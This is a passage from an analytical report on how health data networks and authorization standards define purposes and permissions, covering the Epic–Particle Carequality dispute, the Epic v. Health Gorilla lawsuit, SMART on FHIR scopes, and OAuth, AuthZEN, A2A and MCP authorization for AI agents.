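Epic was also deciding for itself who provided treatment. Before adding a new Carequality entry to its local directory, it reviewed the organization under an internal "Phonebook Policy". Carequality found such policies generally permissible, but this one contained no clear, objective criteria for identifying treatment, and Epic did not supply any when the panel asked. Members of the framework shared a definition of treatment, but whether Epic's customers would respond to requests, which was the largest practical question, depended on a test that nobody outside Epic could apply.

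Epic reviewed 6,450 new entries between January 1 and July 18, 2024. It accepted 6,199 (96%) as treatment and did not load the other 251. Particle accounted for 23 of those 251, and for 3 of the 11 that Epic found not to be treatment. From these figures, the committee concluded that Epic was not treating Particle differently from other companies.

The published figures do not include the number of entries Particle submitted, so readers cannot use them to check that conclusion. Epic would have held back 2.3% of Particle's entries if Particle submitted 1,000, which is below the overall rate of 3.9%, but 23% if it submitted 100.

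The committee also noted 125 entries that Epic had decided not to load and was apparently not discussing with the companies responsible for them. Those companies may not have known that their entries had not been loaded. This is an exception to the earlier point that wrongful refusals are easy to notice, because a clinic whose request goes unanswered may think that the other organization has no records for the patient. A receiver that fails closed should therefore return a reason for refusing, so that the requester can correct a mistake or contest the decision.

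Epic had one month to add objective criteria to its policy. For the next six months, it had to process Particle's new entries within two weeks and state which criterion any rejected entry had failed. These requirements may matter as much for shared meaning as the rulings on the three customers, because a company can't follow a definition that the receiver applies by private judgment.

Particle has also sued Epic under antitrust law. Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025) reports that a federal judge let the monopolization claims proceed in September 2025. The judge found Particle's allegations sufficient but did not decide whether they were true. Still, the suit raises a difficulty for any shared vocabulary, because the organization interpreting a term may compete with the one asking for access.

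### Epic v. Health Gorilla

On January 13, 2026, Epic, three health systems and the health organization OCHIN filed a larger complaint in federal court in California. The main defendant is Health Gorilla, a health information network that connects other companies to Carequality.

The plaintiffs allege that Health Gorilla enabled customers to take nearly 300,000 patient records for commercial purposes. According to The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, they accuse the defendants of using fictitious websites, shell companies and provider identification numbers to hide their activities. The defendants then allegedly marketed the records to personal injury lawyers and inserted junk data into records to avoid detection. The claims include fraud, breach of contract and violations of the federal law against computer misuse.

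Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing and asked the court in February to dismiss the case. It argues that this is a governance dispute, which the parties should have settled through the procedures in their contracts (Becker's Hospital Review, *Health Gorilla files motion to dismiss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems*). The contracts make an exception for urgent court orders, and the two sides disagree about whether that exception let Epic skip them.

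GuardDog Telehealth was the first defendant to settle. Epic's *Defendant GuardDog Telehealth Admits to Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) quotes the agreement, which the parties filed on March 13. In it, GuardDog admitted that it had intended to manage chronic illnesses and monitor patients remotely, but that this "did not happen". Its business had always focused on requesting, reviewing and summarizing medical records and giving them to law firms. It obtained the records "by asserting a treatment purpose" through Carequality.

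Judge Fernando Olguin entered the judgment on March 20, according to Epic's *Federal Court Enters Judgment and Issues Permanent Injunction Against GuardDog* (2026). The judgment permanently bars GuardDog from requesting records through Carequality or TEFCA and gives it a week to delete everything it obtained from them.

The judgment came from a settlement, so no court has tested GuardDog's account at trial. *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, from the health data newsletter Health API Guy, points out that the admissions do not bind the other defendants, although the plaintiffs could use them as evidence. The admissions also concern a small part of the case. Epic attributes 6,000 of the 300,000 records, or 2%, to GuardDog, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Company admits it diverted private patient records to law firms* (2026).

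Even GuardDog's intentions remain in dispute. BriefGlance's *Health Gorilla Fights Back, Claims Deception in Data Scandal* quotes a co-owner who says the company always believed its services were for treatment. According to Health API Guy, GuardDog stated in the settlement that another defendant, Unit 387, had told it the practice was permissible. If so, someone at GuardDog may have sincerely misunderstood a definition that most readers would find clear enough on this point.

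In the settlement, GuardDog also states that Health Gorilla knew about GuardDog's business activities. Health Gorilla responded that GuardDog does not claim to have told it about any use other than treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records*. It added that GuardDog had refused to cooperate with an investigation. In a separate statement, Health Gorilla described 21 recorded meetings between July 2024 and November 2025 in which GuardDog presented its work as telehealth care for patients.

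Epic had accused another defendant, SelfRx, of taking more than 100,000 records, over a third of the alleged total, but Epic dropped those claims in June 2026. *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026) reports that SelfRx now says it does not know who took the records. If someone else was using SelfRx's name, the hospitals that received the requests were misinformed about who was asking for the records as well as, allegedly, the purpose.

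The Sequoia Project, the nonprofit that coordinates TEFCA, lists the case as pending, with the injunction against GuardDog and the dismissal of SelfRx as the main developments. The allegations against Health Gorilla and the other remaining defendants remain unproven.

### What a clearer definition can and cannot fix

In the roster program dispute, the parties disagreed in good faith about what counts as treatment. Better vocabulary helps in such cases because a framework could have one code for records needed for a scheduled visit and another for reviews of a practice's whole roster, and each receiver could decide in advance which to answer. But the parties would first have to notice the difference, and HIPAA had been in force for two decades before this dispute forced Carequality to rule on such a program.

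A more precise code would not have stopped GuardDog from getting records, assuming its admissions are accurate. Preparing summaries for law firms is not treatment under any reasonable reading, and a company willing to use the wrong code can use a narrower wrong code just as easily. A more precise code would, however, make a false statement easier to prove afterward and harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

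A simple model shows what else might help. Let *a* be the probability that a request gets an answer when the company marks it "treatment", and *b* the probability when the company marks it honestly. Let *V* be the value of the record to the company, *d* the probability that someone detects a false code, and *P* the resulting cost to the company. A false code pays if

(*a* − *b*) × *V* > *d* × *P*

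For example, suppose requests labeled as treatment get an answer 90% of the time, requests that honestly state another purpose get one 10% of the time, and a record is worth $50 to the company. Falsely claiming treatment then gains the company an average of $40 per request. If 1% of false requests are detected, being caught would have to cost the company more than $4,000 per request to deter it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a code that opens nearly every record needs either frequent checks or large penalties.

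Defining "treatment" more carefully changes none of these quantities much. Audits raise *d*, and exclusion from the network raises *P* as long as the company can't return under another name. This is presumably why Carequality extended its 12-month bans to successor companies and others with the same owners. Answering more honest requests would raise *b*. The company that collected records for patients might have had no reason to claim treatment if hospitals had reliably answered requests from patients themselves. This would not help a company whose real purpose gives receivers good reason to refuse.

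Intermediaries are a separate point of failure. An implementer that connects customers without checking them lets any false code through, and the plaintiffs allege that Health Gorilla did this. But the Particle dispute suggests that checking customers is difficult. Carequality found that Particle had investigated its customers before admitting them but had not discovered that some of their statements were inaccurate. Particle had reviewed questionnaires, a legal memorandum and a website, and had interviewed one customer several times, but nearly all of this evidence came from the customers. Even if Health Gorilla's account is entirely correct, its 21 meetings would have the same weakness, because hearing a customer repeat an assurance does not verify it.

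Evidence is more useful when it comes from someone other than the company making the claim. Carequality therefore required Particle to get written confirmation from a provider before listing a company that claimed to act for that provider. The provider's privacy officer and the person who manages its relationship with its record software vendor both had to sign. For an agent, the equivalent would be for the pharmacy to confirm with the hospital, without going through the agent's vendor, that the hospital had authorized the agent to renew prescriptions.

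A requester's later behavior is also evidence. A clinic that treats patients produces its own notes, so it should have records to share when other providers ask, while a company that treats nobody would have few. Particle had to confirm within two weeks of activating a new customer that the customer was answering requests. An auditor can use an imbalance such as the 70 to 1 that Epic complained of to decide where to look, though it does not prove misuse. The alleged junk data suggests that companies may learn to fake this signal. A pharmacy could similarly check whether an agent that requests medication histories "for treatment" ever follows up with a prescription or a question from a clinician.

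Carequality also put Particle under six months of extra oversight. Each month, Particle had to report its new directory entries and the number of requests its customers sent and answered. A subcommittee would examine at least ten entries in detail over the six months, including the documents behind each one. The sample is small, but it includes evidence that request counts leave out.

### How disputes can settle a meaning

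The Particle dispute was the first that any company had formally brought in Carequality's ten years, and it took more than six months from filing to final resolution. In rules that took effect on January 6, 2026, Carequality (2025) created a separate procedure for disputes about treatment. The rules separate the question of whether an organization is the type that may request records for treatment from the question of whether it is using that purpose properly, so a real clinic could pass the first test and fail the second.

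Before filing a dispute, a company must research the organization it is challenging. If the organization claims to be a provider, the company checks whether it appears in a federal list of providers enrolled in Medicare. If it claims to act for a provider, the company checks the directory for a signed notice of delegation. These checks are quick and use evidence from outside the organization, but they mainly establish who it is, so an enrolled clinic could pass them and still send a patient's records to a law firm.

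The two companies then have to confer, normally within five business days. If that fails, three members of a standing six-person committee hear the case. At least four of the six must be lawyers who specialize in health privacy or data exchange, and at least two of these lawyers must sit on each case. Each side has to prove the facts its position depends on. A disagreement over a receiver's own rules, such as Epic's Phonebook Policy, follows a different procedure. If a case involves both kinds of disagreement, the committee decides the treatment question first.

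For agents, a procedure like this could settle whether "renew" includes a change of manufacturer, and the answer could be added to the written definition. The procedure would be too slow to decide an individual request, so the receiver would still need a rule for what to do in the meantime. Under the Particle resolution, for example, the disputed program stayed paused until its paperwork was complete.

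Carequality's new rules keep the parties' submissions confidential and allow it to publish the approved findings with redactions. The public version of the 2024 resolution omits the name and description of the roster program. Another company with a similar program can read the four conditions, but it has to guess how closely its program resembles the one Carequality judged.

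## SMART on FHIR: a permission vocabulary for one sector

Besides purpose-of-use codes, American health software has a shared vocabulary for permissions, which specify the records an application may use and what it may do with them. This vocabulary comes from SMART on FHIR, a set of specifications for connecting outside applications, including AI agents, to a hospital's record system.

### How FHIR divides a medical record

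FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is HL7's standard for exchanging health data. It divides a medical record into types called resources, each with a standard name and standard fields. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work in medical records, gives its agents tools for these common types, among others:

| Record type | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Patient | Name, date of birth and similar details |
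| Condition | Problems and diagnoses |
| Observation | Laboratory results, vital signs and social history |
| MedicationRequest | Medication orders |
| DocumentReference | Clinical notes |
| ServiceRequest | Orders for tests and referrals |

The fields still need codes from other vocabularies. An Observation that reports a troponin test needs a LOINC code, for example, and two hospitals can pick different ones, as Nebraska and Dallas did.

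### How to read a scope

SMART builds on OAuth and forms its scopes from FHIR's record types. The Argonaut Project's *SMART Permission Tickets*, a draft specification from a group that develops ways to use FHIR, gives the grammar. The scope `patient/Observation.rs` has three parts:

| Part | Meaning | Other possible values |
|---|---|---|
| `patient` | One patient's records | `user`, for records the signed-in user may access; `system`, for records the application may access in its own right |
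| `Observation` | The record type | Any other type, or an asterisk for all types |
| `rs` | Read and search | `c` for create, `u` for update, `d` for delete |

Wasatch's *Scopes Reference* explains that reading retrieves a single record by its ID, while searching finds all records that match a query. The first version of SMART had only "read" and "write", so permission to create an order also covered changing and deleting it.

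Version 2 separates these operations and lets a scope include search conditions after a question mark. The shortened scope `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` covers the patient's laboratory results but not other observations, such as blood pressure readings. The full scope also contains the web address of the list that defines "laboratory", so a category with the same name from another list won't match.

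Software can tell from the names alone that the second scope is narrower, because it is the first scope plus a condition. Nobody has to write a mapping between the two, as they would for "renew a prescription" and "manage medications". The server grants the overlap between the scopes an application requests and the scopes it is allowed to have. Scopes for the same record type add up, so an application that holds both the first and second scopes gets every observation.

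According to the Argonaut Project, two servers that receive the same request will reach the same set of scopes. They may still release different kinds of records, because each hospital's staff and software assign records to categories. One hospital might file a glucose reading from a patient's home under "laboratory" and another under "vital-signs". A record can also have several categories. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which sets minimum expectations for American systems, specifies that a finer scope covers every record in its category, including those that also belong to other categories. If a hospital labels a drug screening as both "laboratory" and "social-history", an application with only the laboratory scope will get it.

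### Why organizations share this vocabulary

Health organizations had already agreed on FHIR's record types to exchange data, so SMART's designers didn't have to negotiate a separate list of things to protect. Almost any database supports the five operations, so an application's developer and a hospital are unlikely to disagree about what "read" means, and neither has to define a task such as renewal.

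Federal rules gave software companies a strong reason to adopt the vocabulary. *A national survey of digital health company experiences with electronic health record* (2024), by Barker, Maisel and colleagues, explains that regulations finalized in 2020 adopted FHIR and required developers of certified record software to provide standard interfaces by 2022. The online edition of federal regulations, the eCFR, now names version 2.0.0 of SMART's specification, and the adoption of version 1.0.0 expired on January 1, 2026. Certification is voluntary, but several government programs depend on it. According to *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)*, from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification program, the FHIR interface is part of the definition of a basic electronic health record. Developers can test their software before certification, and MITRE's *Inferno Tech Talk Aug 14 2024*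 (2024) describes a downloadable test kit with new checks for SMART scopes and tokens.

US Core lists 24 record types for which certified systems must support read and search scopes. It also requires eight narrower scopes, three for categories of Condition and five for categories of Observation, and recommends one for clinical notes. None of the required scopes lets an application create or change anything, so the best-established part of the vocabulary does not cover renewing a prescription.

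Even this list has small inconsistencies. HL7 notes that the federal rule behind the finer scopes mentions a "Clinical Test" category that US Core does not have. The required scope for social history also uses a slightly different web address for its category list than the laboratory scope. This looks like a typing error, but a server that compares scopes character by character would treat the corrected version as a different permission.

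### How uniformly vendors support it

Between June and November 2022, just before the federal deadline, Barker and colleagues surveyed companies that connect their products to record systems. Of the 141 that responded, 73% had used a standard interface in a working product, 68% had used a vendor's proprietary one, and 57% had used both. Among companies that worked with several vendors, 73% used FHIR extensively, compared with 27% of those that worked with a single vendor. The response rate was only 20%, and most of the companies came from galleries of apps that already worked with record systems, so the survey probably overstates success.

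The survey did not measure support for individual scopes. Evidence on the finer ones comes from vendors' documentation and developers' complaints, which can show that support varies but not how widely. Health Samurai's *SMART on FHIR*, the documentation for a FHIR server, describes search conditions for patient scopes and marks user and system scopes as work in progress. It also says one patient scope permits searches "for all patients on the server". The wording is probably careless, since the patient prefix is meant to limit access to one patient, but a developer who took it literally would expect far more data.

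Greenway Health's *Authorization Scopes* lists scopes in the version 1 format. The record vendor Procentive's published list of server capabilities omits the entry for version 2 permissions. Less than two months before version 1's expiry date, Tonelli (2025) posted *SMART V2 Scopes Are Not Returned Despite Requesting, SMART V1 Works Fine* on an Oracle forum. Vendors' pages can lag behind their software, and the forum post may reflect a developer's mistake. Still, an issuer that relies on a finer scope should check that the receiver returned it. US Core gives applications similar advice.

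Some systems use FHIR's record types with other scope names. Health Gorilla, for instance, has a single scope, `medicationrequest.write`, that covers creating, updating and deleting. A hospital that wanted to allow only creation would have to allow all three or none.

Vendors also divide the record types in their own ways. Epic's *By Interface Type* lists 33 interfaces for Condition, with separate ones for problems, infections, dental findings and other groups. Of these, 28 read or search records, five create them, and none updates or deletes them.

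### What a scope leaves out of a prescription renewal

Suppose the hospital's agent has the scope `patient/MedicationRequest.c` at the pharmacy. The scope lets the agent create a medication request for the patient but does not limit the request to atorvastatin at 20 mg, so the agent could request rosuvastatin instead without exceeding its permission. With `u` in place of `c`, it could change the dose on an existing order.

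According to Oracle's *MedicationRequest REST Endpoints*, the medication request record type covers hospital orders, prescriptions, and medicines that a patient or relative says the patient takes at home. Creating a medication request can therefore mean ordering a drug or only noting that someone already takes it.

The hospital could try adding a search condition that names the drug, but US Core has no finer scope for medication requests, so the hospital would have to arrange this with each pharmacy. A code for 20 mg atorvastatin tablets also doesn't include how many the patient takes each day, so the agent could still double the dose. A more basic problem is that a search condition tests one record against fixed values, while "same as last time" compares two records, so the hospital would need a new scope for every prescription. FHIR's medication request has a field for whether the pharmacy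 may substitute another product, but the agent fills it in when creating the request, so the field can't restrain the agent.

The receiver's system determines whether the letter `c` leads to an order, a draft or an error, and whether a clinician must sign the request. At the software company MediRecords, "create" produces only a draft, and only for partners with a particular license. Oracle's interface can create and modify medication requests, but in *Posting in medicationRequest* (2022), a thread on a developers' forum, an Oracle Cerner employee was not sure that a request created this way could enter the process in which clinicians sign orders. Greenway Health's FHIR system does not support writing.

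HL7's *Add write guidance to MedicationRequest* records a request that US Core support optional writing for software that recommends medication orders for someone else to sign. The group voted 25 to 0 to take no action, reasoning that developers could already use all of US Core's record definitions for writing and that writing needed a bigger discussion across all record types.

The scope also doesn't include the agent's reason for requesting the drug. US Core has fields for why a patient takes a medicine, but they are part of the record and don't give the purpose of the request.

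A receiver can put the missing limits in its own rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes a set of such rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies. Before an agent writes to a medical record, it must get confirmation, link the entry to the right patient and check for duplicates. A medication request must also name the drug and include dosing instructions. These precautions are sensible, but the duplicate check might allow a change of drug and block a faithful renewal, because a renewal closely copies an existing order.

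Turning a written policy into code can also change its meaning. An earlier Cedar rule blocked every order marked "stat" (urgent), although the written policy allowed urgent orders that a user had authorized. The corrected rule requires the user to specify the priority.

The Cedar rules require drug codes from the National Drug Code system, which gives each manufacturer's product its own code. Oracle's documentation instead lists Oracle's own codes and those from RxNorm, a drug vocabulary whose generic codes don't depend on the manufacturer. Atorvastatin from two companies therefore has different National Drug Codes but can share one generic RxNorm code.

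### US guidance and new work on agents

ONC's *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* advises organizations to define which record types an AI system may access, which code systems it may use and how far back its access extends. It also advises specifying whether the system may only read data or also create, update or suggest changes. ONC's example is an agent that may propose an order that still requires human sign-off. This is close to what the hospital needs, but SMART has no letter for "propose". The hospital and pharmacy would have to agree separately that a request the agent creates remains a draft until a clinician signs it.

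ONC expects such limits to apply to an agent's tools as well, including those it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside software. A hospital could give its agent a tool that only drafts renewals, without granting the agent the broader FHIR permission. ONC acknowledges that methods for identity, authorization and delegation are still developing.

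Federal certification may eventually cover more write access. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published in October, says future work will focus on FHIR interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions" and envisions combining them with MCP. For now, the rule mainly removes requirements. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it cuts 14 certification criteria, revises seven and delays decisions on information blocking (practices that obstruct access to health data). *The HTI-5 Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the proposed version had extended the definitions of "access" and "use" to automated tools such as AI agents.

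The Argonaut Project's permission tickets, in a draft dated August 2026, come closer to naming a task. A trusted issuer verifies who is asking for a patient's records and on what basis, then signs a ticket. The application can present the ticket to any hospital in the intended network, and each hospital applies its own policy before issuing a token. Every ticket has a versioned type, such as "patient-self-access-v1", which determines what the hospital must check. Hospitals publish the types they accept and must refuse unknown ones. They must also refuse a ticket if they cannot establish whether the issuer has revoked it.

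The four current types cover only the release of records. A type for prescription renewal could include rules about the drug, dose and signature that a scope can't express. The Argonaut Project does not distinguish between autonomous software and software a person operates, and leaves each hospital or network to decide whether to admit AI agents. It also cautions that scopes are technical boundaries and do not cover all of an application's obligations.

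HL7's AI specification, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, sets out how to label health data that an AI system has created or influenced. A pharmacist could learn from such a label that an AI system drafted a renewal, but not whether the hospital authorized it. The session description for Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) mentions a live rollout in German outpatient care.

Work on how agents should communicate is at an earlier stage. Health Data Management's *HL7 brings standardization prowess to aid wider use of trustworthy AI* reports that HL7's new AI office has begun exploring exchanges between organizations through agents. *Use Case Work Groups*, from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), describes a group scheduled for the first half of 2026 to define health care extensions to MCP and other open agent protocols.

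Some of HL7's publicity is too optimistic about shared codes. An article in its January newsletter (HL7, 2026) argues that when an AI system extracts "Diabetes" from a record and assigns it a specific ICD-10 code, software can check clinical criteria with "zero ambiguity". But "diabetes" could mean type 1 or type 2, so a specific code might add a fact not in the record, as "viral pneumonia" did.

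### What HL7 takes from its own history

In *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI*, Vreeman (2025), HL7's chief AI officer, draws on HL7's experience to argue that open standards free organizations from proprietary formats, and credits FHIR's success mainly to the open community that developed it. But people still often "move faster and further than their health information", because of organizational, business and legal barriers as well as technical ones. Vreeman expects HL7 to adapt agent protocols for use with FHIR, and wants standard descriptions of AI tools' capabilities and their expected inputs and outputs.

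This account gives little weight to regulation. An open community may explain why FHIR was good enough for the government to adopt, but the 2022 deadline gave vendors a reason to support it that was unrelated to openness. Vreeman does stress that HL7 is not a regulator and that others must decide how to use the information its standards make available. HL7 could therefore define a permission for same-drug renewals but could not require a pharmacy to accept it.

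Vreeman's example of provenance, the record of where data came from, is less encouraging. Almost everyone agreed it was valuable, but organizations built their own methods because they had little business reason to share one. Vreeman thinks AI is changing this. Shared definitions of write permissions could stall in the same way, since a pharmacy whose "renew" already works for its own agents gains little by adopting a hospital's definition. Vendors had a federal deadline for read access, but ONC has so far announced only an intention for write access.

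## OAuth, AuthZEN and agent protocols: shared formats, local meanings

SMART's scopes work across hospitals because health organizations had already agreed on FHIR's record types. Most agents work in areas without a shared list of this kind, so developers rely on general authorization standards such as OAuth and AuthZEN, and on the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. These standards set the format of a permission, but each service defines what the permission means.

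### Scopes and structured requests in OAuth

An OAuth scope request is a list of case-sensitive strings separated by spaces, such as `prescriptions.read prescriptions.renew`, and each string adds to what the token permits. "The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework" (Hardt) lets the authorization server define the strings and only recommends that the server document its requirements. The server may grant a different scope from the one the agent requested, but must then return the scope it granted. If the hospital's agent requests `prescriptions.renew` and the pharmacy returns the same string, the exchange doesn't show that the pharmacy's definition of the string includes substitution.

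A scope string is also a poor way to express a permission such as transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) uses this example to introduce an extension that lets software send a structured request with named fields. For a bank transfer, the `type` field might contain `payment_initiation`, and other fields give the amount, the payee and the account number. The bank can show these details to the customer for consent and then enforce them.

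A pharmacy could define a similar type for renewals, with fields for the drug, the dose and whether substitution is allowed. A SMART scope cannot express that last condition. The value of `type` determines which fields a request may contain, but each authorization server controls how to interpret that value. One pharmacy might take "no substitution" to exclude only other drugs, while another might also exclude the same drug from other manufacturers. The extension offers five reusable fields, including `actions` and `datatypes`, but each service defines their values. A group that wants many servers to use the same type can name it with a web address it controls, so that no other group picks the same name by accident. Servers may still apply the definition differently.

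The extension requires a server to refuse any request that contains an unknown type or field. A pharmacy that has never defined a substitution field would therefore reject the hospital's request instead of ignoring the condition.

Software has no standard way to tell which of two structured requests is broader. Permission to write includes permission to read in one service but may not in another, so software has to know each type's rules to compare them. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, points out that the extension also lacks a standard way to describe a type, so developers depend on agreements made outside the protocol. Zehavi's draft would let software look up a type's description and learn which details a rejected request lacked. That would help the hospital's developers find the substitution field, but they would still need to know how the pharmacy interprets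 it.

### AuthZEN and the questions it standardizes

Many organizations use one piece of software to decide whether to allow a request and another to enforce that decision. The enforcing software, called the policy enforcement point, might be a gateway in front of the pharmacy's prescription system. It holds each request and sends a query to the policy decision point, which applies the pharmacy's rules and returns yes or no. AuthZEN, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, defines the messages between these two points. Olivier, a co-chair of the group that develops it, stresses that AuthZEN is not a policy language and does not dictate where the decision point gets its information.

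Each question to the decision point has four parts:

| Part | Example for a renewal |
|---|---|
| Subject | The physician for whom the agent acts |
| Action | `renew` |
| Resource | The patient's atorvastatin prescription |
| Context | The agent's identity and the time of the request |

AuthZEN separates refusals from errors caused by malformed requests, so the gateway can distinguish cases where the pharmacy's policy forbids an act from cases where the software could not parse the request.

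OAuth's specifications leave the decision to issue a token to local policy. *AuthZEN Profile for OAuth 2.0 Token Issuance* (Gazitt, 2026) proposes that authorization servers use AuthZEN to request this decision from a policy decision point. The requests would then share a format, but two pharmacies could still reach opposite decisions on the same request.

In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced two AuthZEN working group drafts that extend the standard to AI agents. One of them, COAZ, covers tool calls made through MCP. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) describes it as a standard way to map a tool and its inputs to AuthZEN's four parts. In an example from the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, Alice's agent calls a tool named `get_customer` with a customer number and a case number. Alice becomes the subject,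 `get_customer` the action and the customer the resource, while the agent's identity and the case number go into the context. The company can therefore let the agent look up this customer for Alice but no others, which a general scope for reading customer records could not do.

In this example, the action's name is the tool's name. If one pharmacy calls its tool `renew_prescription` and another calls it `refill_rx`, a rule written for the first will not work for the second. *Updated COAZ proposal* (Auto De Medeiros, 2026), a message to the working group's mailing list, reported that some members wanted standard action names and resource types, and that COAZ seemed to omit them on purpose. A competing proposal from a member named Martin included such names. Martin (2026) also advised against changing MCP's own schema, since the MCP community would have to approve the change and its software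 kits would have to support it. The standard names, as Auto De Medeiros describes them, would have covered MCP's concepts, presumably things like calling a tool, but would not have defined a prescription renewal.

The other draft, AARP, deals with actions that policy cannot allow yet. In the OpenID Foundation's example, an agent tries to pay a vendor more than a set amount. The decision point signals that the payment needs approval, and the agent keeps a reference to the pending request. The payment can go ahead only after a manager approves it and the decision point applies the policy again. A pharmacy could use this to tell the hospital's agent that a substitution needs the physician's approval. That would be better than an unexplained refusal, but the pharmacy's policy determines when to ask, so a pharmacy that counts substitution as part of "renew" would never ask for approval.

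### What A2A and MCP leave open

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol originally from Google, lets one agent hand a task to another. Its first full version came out in March 2026. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, describes how an A2A agent can stop mid-task and signal that it needs authorization. If that agent is working for another, the other agent can pause its own task too, until the request reaches someone who can decide. The current draft of A2A does not define what the resulting approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. By default, the agent may not assume that the approval extends to later messages in the same task.

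An A2A message also has no field that names the requested operation. The receiving agent publishes a list of its skills, but it has to infer from free text which one the caller wants. If the hospital's agent writes "please sort out this patient's atorvastatin", the pharmacy's agent has to judge whether that is a request for a renewal.

AGNTCY's task-based access control currently grants permission by tool rather than by task, so an agent that may use a tool for one task may use it for any other. An administrator writes rules that list tools, such as `gmail_find_email`, and marks each rule as allowing a calling service to use them, denying it or requiring approval. The software checks the rules at every call, so a change can take effect at the next one.

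AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the caller declares the skill, actions and resources it intends to use. In the project's example, an agent declares that it wants to restart one named payment service. The declaration may only narrow what the caller could already do, so that an agent cannot gain a power by claiming to have it, and the receiver refuses work that goes beyond the declaration. The extension is still a proposal, and AGNTCY does not yet issue approvals tied to a single task. Even with both in place, the user's overall goal would remain free text. A person could read it when approving a step, but no server could check a call against it.

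If the hospital's agent declared a skill from the pharmacy's published list, the pharmacy would not have to guess which of its terms the agent meant. The hospital would still have to find out what the pharmacy includes in that term.

MCP's authorization rules have also become more precise without addressing this problem. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* reviews six refinements from July 2026. For example, software must check which server issued an authorization response if the response names the issuer, and must not reuse one server's credentials with another. The foundation says the refinements introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts. They make it harder to confuse two issuers, but they don't prevent organizations from interpreting "renew" differently.

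The OAuth working group has begun a broader review. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports a series of meetings in September and October 2026 on whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. The September 14 meeting concerned how software proves that it holds the key a token is tied to. This proof protects against the use of stolen tokens, regardless of what the tokens permit.

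### Carrying a permission across domains

Some proposals address organizational boundaries directly. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, argues that existing token systems were designed for a single trust domain and only a few steps of delegation. Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, give the example of a company whose support agent needs to use a partner's ticketing system, but the partner cannot verify the company's tokens. Their August 2026 text is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

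Under their proposal, the agent carries a signed credential that the partner can check. It must state the agent's identifier, its type, the scopes it may request and the organization that issued it. The partner then maps the scopes to its own policy. When agent A delegates work to agent B, the draft calculates what B may do as an intersection of four sets:

B's scope = what A may delegate ∩ what B holds itself ∩ what A granted ∩ what the receiver's policy allows

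The result cannot be larger than any of the four sets, so authority should never grow as it passes along. But this guarantee applies to the permitted acts, and software that compares only scope names does not provide it. If all four lists contain "renew", the intersection includes "renew", even when the pharmacy's definition covers changing the drug and the hospital's does not.

Diaconu and colleagues list this danger among their threats as "claim semantic drift", in which two domains interpret the same statement differently and reach a decision that neither intended. They forbid receivers to assume that statements mean the same in both domains, and recommend checking that an explicit mapping exists. They do not supply the mappings, which no one could write without knowing each organization's permissions.

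Under the draft, organizations may add their own statements to a credential, and a receiver that does not recognize one should ignore it and log it without rejecting the credential. This is harmless if the statement only describes the agent, but it could grant the agent too much if the statement restricts its permissions. For example, if the hospital adds "no substitution" and the pharmacy ignores it, the agent gets the broader permission. The structured OAuth requests described earlier are safer because a server must refuse a field it does not recognize.

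Even the draft's sample credential doesn't follow the draft's own vocabulary. It uses "authorizedCapabilities" where the rules require "authorizedScopes", omits the required field for the issuing domain, and gives the agent's type as "customer-service", which is not one of the five standard types. The sample is illustrative and the mismatch is probably an oversight, but a receiver that followed the rules would have to reject the credential.

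### How general the gap is

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, April 2026), a broader comparison of 18 agent protocols including MCP and A2A, found the same pattern. It examined the protocols at three levels: delivering messages, giving them a common structure, and making sure that both sides understand them alike. Most had increasingly mature support for delivery and structure but offered little for asking what a request means, aligning context or verifying that an action matches the intention.

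Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask which Springfield. Current protocols can deliver and parse the instruction, but have no built-in step for asking that question. Developers therefore put the step in prompts or application-specific code, which creates maintenance work that is easy to overlook. Older agent languages such as FIPA ACL gave messages formal meanings but had little flexibility. The comparison covers what protocols specify, so it does not show how often agents misunderstand each other, and a capable model may well ask which Springfield even if no rule requires it.

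Agents also need more than agreement on meaning. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) include "semantic delegation gaps" in a combination of problems that they believe existing mechanisms do not address. But they identify the main unresolved gaps as enforcement while the agent is running and "aggregation bounds", presumably limits on what an agent can achieve by combining calls that are each permitted. Even if a hospital and a pharmacy agreed on exactly what "renew" means, the pharmacy would still have to check each call, and might want to detect an agent that renewed the same prescription five times in a day.

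### Matching scopes to a task by meaning

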